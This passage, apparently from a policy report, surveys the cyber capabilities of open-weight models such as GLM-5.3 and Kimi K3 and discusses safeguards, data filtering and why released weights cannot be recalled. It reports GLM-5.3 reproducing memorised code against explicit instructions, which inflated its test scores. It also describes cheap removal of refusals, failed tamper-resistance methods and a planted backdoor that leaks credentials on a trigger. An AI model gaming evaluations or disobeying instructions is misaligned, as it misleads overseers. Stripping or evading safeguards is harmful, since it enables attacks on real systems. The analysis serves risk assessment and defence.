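CAISI's results seem to conflict with this because one of its tests used 30 cyber requests written to have an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. When CAISI gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for an exploit without mentioning any victim, it never refused either. GLM-5.2 would probably not have refused a SaferAI task that looked like ordinary security work.

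GLM-5.2 apparently responded more to the stated purpose of a request than to the work involved. That is a sensible way to treat security professionals, who write exploits as part of their job, but it offers little protection against an attacker who doesn't reveal their purpose.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models CAISI tested, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The test is therefore evidence about the model's safeguards, not about how much it would help someone make a weapon.

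### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight hacking model only briefly. CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 soon outperformed it on ExploitBench, scoring 32%. The GLM-5.3 model card also lists Kimi K3 at about 32%, and its figure for GLM-5.2 is only three points above CAISI's, so Z.ai's ExploitBench scores don't look badly inflated.

CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later Anthropic published its own tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and restricted to a limited group because it could build complete exploits without human help.

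Anthropic ran the tests in isolated environments. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reported that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about six percentage points in favour of Mythos Preview to three in favour of GLM-5.3, so the results don't show which model has the higher success rate.

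The attempts were probably not independent. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, so the 410 attempts were presumably ten at each flaw. One model could succeed 50 times by exploiting five flaws on every attempt, and another by exploiting nearly all of them once or twice. The second model would be much more useful to an attacker, who can repeat an attempt until it works.

In Anthropic's other automated test, a model had to take over a program's control flow, which means making the program run instructions the attacker chooses. The programs came from projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for finding bugs in open-source software. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 randomly selected tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.2, Opus 4.6, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did not succeed on any, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

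These numbers are too small to be strong evidence on their own. If GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 were equally good and had four successes between them, all four would be GLM-5.3's about 6% of the time by chance. The test is more persuasive alongside ExploitBench, where the difference between the two models is large.

Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session, the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned known browser flaws into a working exploit chain. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of model run time, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

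These results are closer to Meta's Cyber 2 scenario, the discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws, than Code World Model's results were. But expert researchers guided the search for such flaws, and the reported results include no comparison with what the same researchers could do without the model or with an older model.

Two other groups published results at the end of October. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This matches Z.ai's own claim. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, focused on longer attacks. It had already run three sets of tests on a self-hosted copy of GLM-5.2, which did best on the narrowest set, according to *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

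GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once and refused none of them, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. This was the best result by an open-weight model in Irregular's tests. Leading closed models had completed nine of ten scenarios in one evaluation and 12 of 12 in another.

With so few scenarios, the Wilson interval for GLM-5.3's success rate is wide, from about 8% to 50%. The interval for nine successes out of ten is about 60% to 98%. Even allowing for the small samples and differences between the sets of scenarios, the closed models were very probably better. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was also close to the frontier on narrow tasks and further behind on long attacks.

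Irregular also found that recall from memory affects many of these scores. In tests of finding flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 had reconstructed code from memory in roughly 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined, so it may have recalled a published flaw instead of discovering it. In a separate test, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the researchers explicitly told it not to. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) likewise reported these violations separately from the successful attacks.

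An exploit recalled from memory is still useful to an attacker if the target is still vulnerable. But recall helps only with flaws that resemble something in the training data, so a high score from recall is weak evidence about Cyber 2. CAISI had seen a similar warning sign in GLM-5.2, which was about equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking but scored significantly below it on a private software engineering test that neither model could have seen in training.

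### What it cost to remove the refusals

Anthropic also made a version of GLM-5.3 with weakened refusals. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* reports that this took about 2,200 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single processor) and cost about $4,400 in computing.

The modified model refused about 3% of one standard set of harmful requests, 2% of a second and 12% of a third. The average is about 6%, which is the figure Tom's Hardware gives. Before the change, GLM-5.3 refused about as often as Anthropic's own models. After it, the model's scores on scientific tests were about the same, and its scores on some of the cyber tests fell by only a few per cent.

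OpenAI had assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars retraining gpt-oss. Removing refusals alone cost Anthropic about $4,400, roughly a thousandth of that. This figure excludes the researchers' time and skill, so a beginner couldn't get the same result just by spending the same amount, but could use a modified copy that someone else had shared.

Removing refusals doesn't give a model new abilities, and GLM-5.3 had refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios in the first place. Removing them would matter most to people who make openly harmful requests, perhaps because they don't know how to split an attack into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic's experiment also differs from OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning, which included training in biology and hacking.

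### How far to trust the results

Anthropic had reason to emphasise the danger of GLM-5.3, a cheap model that anyone can download and that competes with Anthropic's closed models. Tom's Hardware points out that the company was also considering a stock market listing and campaigning for regulation when it published its tests.

This conflict of interest matters less than it might for findings about hacking ability. Z.ai itself claimed that GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's exploitation scores, and CAISI, Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute all found the model strong. Z.ai might exaggerate to sell its product, and a competitor might exaggerate to raise alarm, but the government institutes have less reason to.

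Fasano and colleagues' choice to compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview is more questionable, because Mythos Preview was about four months old when GLM-5.3 launched. By then Anthropic had Mythos 5, which scored far higher on ExploitBench in Z.ai's table. GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Anthropic's April capabilities, at least in writing exploits, but not with the best closed models of August. A four-month lag is at the short end of AISI's range, so the open models seem to have matched at least part of the April jump without falling further behind.

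Anthropic's statement that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards" is also more a judgement than a measurement. Z.ai had described several layers of protection, and the unmodified model refused many harmful requests. But Z.ai's request screening and monitoring work only when people use its service. Anthropic's results suggest that the protections that remain when someone runs the weights privately are weak.

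Some commentators thought the alarm was excessive. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who warned after the launch that open-weight models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". It then cites a joint US and UK evaluation of Kimi K3 in July, in which the model failed to run its own code on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20.

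That was a fair point about Kimi K3, but GLM-5.3 later produced 50 complete exploits in Anthropic's runs of the same benchmark. The argument remains stronger as a comparison with closed models, which were still well ahead.

Running costs are another reason for doubt. Tom's Hardware argues that running a modified GLM-5.3 at a useful speed would take an enormous amount of computing power. At one byte per parameter, the precision CAISI used for GLM-5.2, the weights alone fill about 753 GB of memory, far more than a home computer has. But an attacker could rent the hardware. Eight H200 processors, the type CAISI used, have about 1,100 GB of memory in total and would cost $16 an hour at two dollars each, the rate implied by Anthropic's bill.

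AISI's figures also suggest that cost is a modest obstacle. It estimated that a long cyber-range run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's prices, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6. These are hosted-service prices, which a private copy might not match. Still, the hardware needed for a private copy probably excludes casual users more than organised criminals, and GLM-5.3-Flash is easier to run.

### What testing after release can change

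An outside test of public weights has some advantages over a review arranged by the developer. METR depended on OpenAI's cooperation to review the gpt-oss work, but CAISI could simply download GLM-5.2. Testers can also return to the same weights a year later with better tools and check whether the first assessment missed something.

AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. If the lag is four months, a company that takes six months to install a critical patch is too slow. AISI repeated advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to improve basic security and adopt AI-assisted defences.

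Z.ai argued that open access helps defenders directly, because maintainers of open-source software and small security teams should not depend on a few closed providers. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the company and Chinese security teams had used Z.ai's systems to find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Z.ai also announced a programme to audit selected projects and give them access to the model.

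These findings are valuable if Z.ai's count is accurate, but Z.ai planned to publish the weights two weeks after the launch, when many of the affected projects would probably not have issued a patch. Anyone who downloaded the weights could then start looking for the same flaws. At the launch, only 53 of the flaws, about 2%, were public, and Z.ai was still notifying projects about thousands of others.

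Testing can also inform the next release, by the same developer or another. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 with no reported misuse tests, then withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. The delay followed the British and American assessments, but Z.ai attributed it to the new model's abilities, and there is no evidence that the assessments influenced it.

Two weeks would also have been little time for a thorough outside review. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release, and its parent agency published it nine days later (NIST, 2026). By then, Moonshot AI had announced that it would release Kimi K3's weights at the end of July.

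If CAISI had found in July that GLM-5.2 could break into well-defended networks by itself, CAISI could have warned the networks' owners, and Z.ai could have added safeguards to its own service. But neither could have changed the copies people had already downloaded.

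## Why published weights cannot be recalled, and which safeguards travel with them

After launch, a company that runs a model on its own servers can close the accounts of people who misuse it, as Anthropic did with Claude, strengthen the safeguards for every user at once, or switch the model off.

The developer of an open-weight model loses these controls as the file spreads, and most of them disappear with the first download.

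### From download to private use

A developer may know who downloaded its model, but it can't monitor what they type into their own copies. Closing a downloader's account doesn't stop them from using the model, because their copy runs without an account.

The developer also can't update copies of the model that others have downloaded. Most people install security patches for ordinary software because the patches protect them, but an attacker has no reason to install a version that refuses more requests. This year the security company Mindgard told Moonshot AI that it had bypassed the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model. Mindgard had received no reply when CBS News published its article. Even an immediate fix would have reached only the users of Moonshot's own service and anyone who chose to download the new version.

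Next, people mirror the file by putting copies on other sites. Some share it over BitTorrent, which lets users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to each other. The developer can still delete its own copy but can no longer withdraw the model.

Many people can't run a large model until someone compresses it, usually by storing each weight less precisely. At half a byte per parameter instead of one, for example, GLM-5.3 needs

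753 × 10⁹ × 0.5 bytes ≈ 377 GB

A compressed copy of the model differs from the original file, so a site that searches only for exact copies will miss it. Someone may also merge the model with others, such as by averaging their weights. The merged model derives from several models and may not carry any of their names, which makes it hard to decide whose removal request a site should honor.

Fine-tuning can change the model's behaviour. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals have appeared since its release. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in joint guidance that compression and merging can also weaken a model's protections without making it worse at its tasks, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Each altered copy can then spread in the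 same way as the original.

Finally, when someone runs one of these copies on a private computer, the developer gets no logs, so it may never learn if the model is used in an attack.

### LLaMA: takedown requests after a leak

Meta's first LLaMA models had up to 65 billion parameters. On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the weights only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Runaway LLaMA*. Meta said it would approve applicants case by case.

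A week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and that the model was easy to get through several torrents. Someone proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's GitHub page.

Users also uploaded the weights to GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta began filing takedown requests. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, shared one of the requests and cautioned users against uploading the weights, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. The repository that the request targeted went offline.

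A copyright notice from Meta (2023), dated 20 March and apparently part of the same effort, led GitHub to act against a network of 403 repositories. GitHub tracks forks, which are copies that remain linked to an original, so it could apply one complaint to all of them.

BitTorrent has no central company that can take a file down. As long as one person with the complete file keeps sharing it, others can download it. Meta was in a stronger position than the developer of an open-weight model normally is, because it had never permitted public distribution and at least some hosting sites cooperated. Even so, it could make LLaMA harder to find but could not recover the copies people had already downloaded.

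### WizardLM-2: withdrawn within hours

In April 2024 WizardLM, a team at Microsoft, published WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later. In a statement of 16 April that Android Authority reproduced, the team said it had "accidentally missed" a required toxicity test. On its Hugging Face page, the team apologised, said it was unfamiliar with the new release process and promised to publish the model again after finishing the test.

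Microsoft had a process that should have prevented this. Its Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication, according to a report relayed in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. The researchers published without completing that process.

By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. The hosting company OctoAI had already made WizardLM-2 available to its customers as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so a search for the original name might not have found it. OctoAI described this in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, a post about the test that Microsoft had missed.

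Microsoft also had much less legal basis for takedown requests than Meta did with LLaMA. The team had released two sizes of WizardLM-2 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the files. The licensor can't revoke that licence for people who follow its terms. A third size, with 70 billion parameters, was due in the following days, and Microsoft could still withhold it because nobody outside the company had a copy.

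The copies probably did little harm. The test covered violent or disturbing content, not serious attacks, and the largest WizardLM-2 model was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, which was already public. But a much more dangerous model could have spread in the same few hours.

### What a developer can do after release

If a released model turns out to be dangerous, removing it from the main hosting sites is still worthwhile. Removal stops people from finding the model by chance and may deter someone who doesn't know where else to look. It does little against an organised group, which can keep its own copy or find a torrent.

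Licence terms are also unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime. They can restrain an identifiable company with assets, and they can give a hosting site grounds to remove a file.

Warnings to defenders are more promising because they don't depend on controlling the copies. If a developer discovers that its model can exploit a certain kind of flaw, it can tell the people who maintain the affected software. Özcan and colleagues also recommend stronger cybersecurity for power grids and nuclear facilities, and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Such measures work whichever model an attacker uses, but they take time, which is a problem when the attacker already has the model.

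Microsoft and NVIDIA's October 2026 guidance is for organisations that run open-weight models themselves. It covers 30 types of risk and starts with provenance, meaning where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it. The companies recommend checking a cryptographic signature, which shows whether the downloaded file is the one the developer published. If there is no signature, the organisation should record the file's integrity as an open risk.

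Testing a model's behavior is not a substitute for this check. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. When the researchers ran the model in a coding tool, it handed over a project's credentials once a particular trigger appeared. A tester who didn't know the trigger could easily miss the backdoor.

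The guidance also recommends input filters, output checks, limits on access and use, and human oversight. An organisation can update these controls quickly, whereas new weights may come too late. The organisation should also watch for altered versions of its model and newly reported weaknesses, since attackers may read the same reports.

This is good advice for a bank or hospital that uses an open-weight model, but it doesn't constrain an attacker, who can choose not to install the filters. The guidance therefore helps with accidents, tampering and misuse of a company's own system, but not with the deliberate attacks that preparedness evaluations are mainly about.

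### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can offer a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights. Users may then find problems that the developer's tests missed, and the developer can still fix them for everyone or decide not to publish. Z.ai planned a hosted preview of about two weeks for GLM-5.3, and Meta ran Muse Spark on its own services before releasing weights based on a later version.

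A preview before the weights are released is a poor test of what happens afterwards. It shows what people can do with the original model while the developer is screening their requests, not what they could do after retraining it. An attacker who expects the weights in two weeks can also wait for them. A preview makes most sense if outside testers get access to the weights and the developer has decided in advance which findings would stop the release.

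Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might in future share some weights only with verified users, for approved purposes in high-stakes fields. They compare this to restricted access to medical databases, and acknowledge that such a system would need careful new design. That care is needed because access limits can fail quickly, and Meta's limits on LLaMA lasted only a week.

A single leak is enough to end a limited release, so the risk grows with the number of recipients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each recipient independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking the file. With 100 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is

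1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

and with 1,000 recipients it is over 99%. Sharing weights with a few laboratories that have good security could therefore work, but sharing them with thousands of verified users would probably end up as a public release. Giving users access to a hosted model avoids this problem, because they never receive the file.

### Training a model to resist tampering

The other approach is to build the safeguard into the weights, so that every copy includes it. A model's trained refusals are already in the weights, but they are easy to remove. Anthropic did so with GLM-5.3 for about $4,400 of computing. Researchers have therefore tried to make models tamper-resistant, so that removing the safeguard takes a lot of time, money or data.

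Safeguards that developers add after the main training have performed poorly so far. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened, against nine kinds of tampering. It tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, as a persistent attacker might. It counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%, since a model that answers every request is of little use if it has lost its general knowledge.

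For each of the 21 models, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. The team also cites a review of tamper-resistant methods, whose inventors often reported that they withstood thousands of steps of hostile retraining. When other researchers attacked the best of these methods, they lasted only several hundred steps. A preparedness report that relies on such a defence should therefore include an attack by someone other than its inventor.

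These methods probably fail because they leave most of what the model has learned in place. Safety training mostly teaches a model not to use an ability, and a little more training can undo that.

### Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out

Another option is to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. They trained some models on all the text. For the others, they first removed documents about dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications.

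The filtering had two stages:

- A program searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which the researchers had made by having a language model extract key terms from 24,453 papers on relevant topics. About 92% of the documents in the main training set passed this stage.
- A small classifier, a model trained to sort texts into categories, read the documents that contained two or more of the terms. It let through harmless ones, such as a general biology text that mentions pathogens.

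The strongest version of the filter skipped the second stage, a classifier, and removed every document the blocklist caught, between 8% and 10% of the total. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a harmless proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. They had to clean up the test first because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version that kept them from comparing the answers side by side. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities.

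The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant papers, over about 10,000 steps. In each step, the model saw up to

16 × 2,048 = 32,768 tokens

The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected only by methods applied after training. They also still lacked the filtered-out knowledge after the researchers trained them on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same harmless training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous material. This matters because most people who fine-tune a model do not intend to make it dangerous and may not check whether they have.

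### How much retraining is enough?

The 10,000 steps that the safeguard resisted are inexpensive to run. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a run of that length would take about ten hours on a single H200 processor and cost $50. They conclude that someone with a suitable dataset could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. A much larger model would cost more to retrain, but still very little compared with the millions of dollars OpenAI assumed an attacker might spend on gpt-oss.

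O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a very large amount of training, and argue that the attacker's main difficulty would be getting good data. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, although they cover more than biology. An attacker would also need experts who could recognise which papers were useful, and those experts may not need much help from a model.

Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering by leaving viral proteins out of the training data for models that work with protein sequences instead of ordinary language. The filtered models, particularly the larger ones, were worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. But the missing sequences were in a public database, and training on them restored the ability. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took 12 to 20 hours of processor time and cost at most about $80. Data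 filtering therefore protects a model better when the missing material is hard to collect or requires expertise to select.

### What filtering did not stop

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. An attacker could get the same effect by letting the model search the web.

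The researchers point out that someone who can find the right paper has less need of the model. That is true if the answer is in the abstract, but a model that can read and combine a hundred papers might save even an expert a lot of work. Circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use the supplied text, so combining it with filtering worked better than either alone. No model resisted an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the text.

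The team also trained the models on invented documents containing false information about biological threats. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the documents still made the models more familiar with biological concepts.

The study's models were much weaker than gpt-oss or GLM-5.3, could not act as agents and answered only written questions. Their low scores on WMDP-Bio don't rule out that a larger filtered model with tools could guide someone through laboratory work.

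### Why gpt-oss showed no clear effect

OpenAI used a milder form of filtering for gpt-oss. It removed some hazardous text with filters it had already used for GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets by about half. To test whether this had made the model worse at biology, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that performs similarly on general tests and whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. They trained o4-mini not to refuse, using the same data they had used for gpt-oss.

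In biology, gpt-oss scored about as well as its general ability would predict. If filtering biology data out of its training had worked, it should have done noticeably worse than o4-mini. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the filtering had brought no easy gains in safety. They also saw a possible advantage, since an attacker might not gain much by putting the missing data back.

The gpt-oss result is evidence that partial filtering does little, but not that thorough filtering would fail, so it doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. Removing only half of a dataset may still let a large model learn the same facts from the papers that remain. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document, even if that meant removing some irrelevant ones. Their comparison was also better controlled, because their models differed only in the data they saw, while gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate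 products that may differ in many ways.

Readers of a preparedness report learn little from a statement such as "we filtered the training data." They also need to know how much data the developer removed and whether removing it made the model worse at the dangerous task.

### Newer methods

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to make filtering more precise by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, which let them keep more of the useful text. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30.

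That figure describes the model before anyone tampers with it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how much retraining on medical papers a filtered model needs before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered one. For models with about a billion parameters, 0.10 million tokens were enough after document filtering and 0.23 million after token filtering. Token filtering held up better, but by a much smaller margin than the earlier comparison might suggest.

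Glarou and Jaggi's own method uses some of the removed documents instead of discarding them all. Every 50 training steps, they took one step that adjusted the model's weights to make its predictions of medical text worse. The resulting model needed 2.09 million tokens of retraining, about 20 times as many as after document filtering, and its general performance suffered little. The advantage was only threefold for the smallest model they tested, which suggests that the method may work better on larger models.

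Two million tokens is still very little text, perhaps 16 long books, and only about 0.01% of the model's original training data. The token count is much lower than the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance* partly because the two studies tested recovery differently. None of these studies shows that a large, capable model can keep such a safeguard against an attacker with the right data and a few thousand dollars.

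### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. Much of what someone would need to know to modify a virus fits this description. Filtering works less well for general tendencies, such as producing toxic language, which a model can pick up from many sources.

Hacking involves some precise knowledge, such as the details of a particular flaw, and a developer could remove published exploits and solutions to security exercises from the training data. But most of the work takes the same skills as ordinary programming, which a coding model is supposed to have. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses coding as an example of a trade-off between safety and usefulness, since strong coding ability is valuable but could also help with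 cyberattacks.

Ordinary security work is also hard to separate from offensive work. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that marks hazardous documents during training instead of deleting them. For biology, ordinary encyclopedia text was enough to preserve the model's general knowledge. For cybersecurity, the researchers marked only 849 documents as hazardous but added 4,173 on harmless or unmarked security topics, because the model was otherwise likely to refuse legitimate questions.

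An attacker can also replace missing cyber data more easily. A computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works, so a model can practise by trial and error without expert texts. Checking a laboratory procedure may take days or weeks and requires equipment. Practice at cyber tasks seems to have helped GLM-5.3 far more than gpt-oss, but filtering the original training text would not prevent either model from learning this way.

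A model can still use information that was filtered out of its training data if someone supplies it as text, and this weakness is also more serious in hacking. A coding agent normally has access to the target's source code, error messages and documentation, so it can look up much of what the filter removed.

For a coding model, filtering the training data is most useful against biological risks, which have the least to do with coding. Few programmers need their coding assistant to know virology, so Meta could probably have removed much of Code World Model's biological knowledge without making the model worse at coding. It could not have removed the ability to find and exploit software flaws without weakening the model's coding, so tests before release matter more for cyberattacks.

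## What other open-weight releases report, and what reviewers and rules ask for

Few developers of open-weight models have published anything like OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss, or even Meta's simpler tests of Code World Model. The broadest evidence comes from RAND's *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. (A family is a group of related models, such as the two sizes of gpt-oss.) The paper proposes four requirements for "proportional evaluation", numbered PE1 to PE4. One family met all four, and most met none.

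"Most" of 37 means at least 19, so at most 17 families met some but not all of the requirements. The researchers attribute the shortfall to existing evaluation practices, which were largely designed for closed models and don't account for the distinct risks of open weights.

The count is a better measure of developers' habits than of danger. A family that meets none of the requirements may consist of models too small to use for a serious attack, yet it counts as much as the strongest model on the list. Some developers may also have run tests they never published, although people outside the company can't use unpublished tests to judge a release.

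The Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning* (2025) compared developers on the narrower question of whether their models' safeguards are built to survive retraining. It found no tamper-resistant safeguards in xAI's Grok 1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3 family. It is hard to blame the developers much, since the available methods have mostly failed when outsiders attacked them.

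### Kimi K3 and other recent models

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, after the period RAND reviewed. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 104 billion at a time. The company's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives scores on more than 40 benchmarks in coding, office work, reasoning and vision, but none is a dedicated test of biological or cyber misuse.

The nearest thing is a footnote reporting how often rival models refused tasks in Moonshot AI's own coding benchmark, which includes some cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of the 80 tasks and GPT-5.5 refused three. There is no such figure for Kimi K3. The count is apparently meant to explain the rivals' scores, not to assess anyone's safeguards.

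Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), also warns that the model can be too proactive and may make unexpected decisions when a user's instructions are ambiguous. This warning concerns accidents rather than deliberate attacks.

Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3's hacking ability, and unusually they did so before the weights were due. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for publishing the weights. They used the same 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that AISI had given GLM-5.2. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best US models step 28.5.

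Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 40%. The best closed models succeeded six or seven times. Still, the institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone gave it network access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. In the same evaluation, the model failed to run its own code on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, but these findings make that failure less reassuring than it looks when quoted alone.

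The way Kimi K3 was hosted limited the institutes to a selection of tests. They reported no biology results and no retraining. Moonshot AI then released the weights and a technical report, according to TechInformed's *Open-Weight AI Model Kimi K3 Completes Simulated Network Attack*. A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found that the model kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches better than GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 also solved some of Irregular's long attack scenarios, on which every publicly evaluated model had scored 0% at the end of 2025.

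| Model | Misuse results from the developer | Worst-case retraining by the developer | Outsiders' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Biology and hacking | Yes | SecureBio ran tests and METR reviewed the method before release |
| Code World Model (September 2025) | Biology, chemistry and hacking | No | SecureBio supplied some of the tests |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | None that CAISI could find | None reported | AISI, CAISI and others tested it after release |
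| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | None in the model card or launch post | None reported there | AISI and CAISI tested hacking before the weights were due |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Hacking only | None reported | CAISI, Anthropic and others tested it |

The oldest assessment in the table is the most thorough, although the later models are much better at hacking. The later assessments may be less thorough partly because the companies behind them have not published a risk framework. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists the twelve developers that had published one by 21 April 2026, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are not among them. AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro's cyber capabilities after its release, but a government's tests can't replace a developer's own account of why it thought the release was safe.

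### Deciding who the attacker is

OpenAI retrained gpt-oss and Meta did not retrain Code World Model largely because the two companies assumed different attackers. Zhang's paper proposes that developers describe the attacker in a standard form before designing any tests. The description has six attributes, each divided into tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Writes prompts in an existing interface | Makes breakthroughs in what models can do |
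| Prior domain knowledge (such as virology or hacking) | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a cluster of up to four | An institution with 100 or more members |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large facilities, such as high-containment laboratories |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day | Six months or more |

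Infrastructure has four tiers and the other attributes have five, which allows

5⁵ × 4 = 12,500

different attackers. A developer can obviously test against only a few of them, so the choice matters as much as the description.

Zhang works through two examples. The first is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has access to a university laboratory and almost no money, and has been planning for months. Because this person doesn't need a model to explain microbiology, a developer should test whether the model helps with planning and logistics, and should recruit volunteers with real expertise. The second is a criminal group of five that understands AI tools fairly well, knows little about its targets and wants money within a week. For this group, the better test is whether the model speeds up research on a target and supplies the missing hacking knowledge. Both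 could be called "moderately capable" attackers, but a test designed for one would be a poor test for the other.

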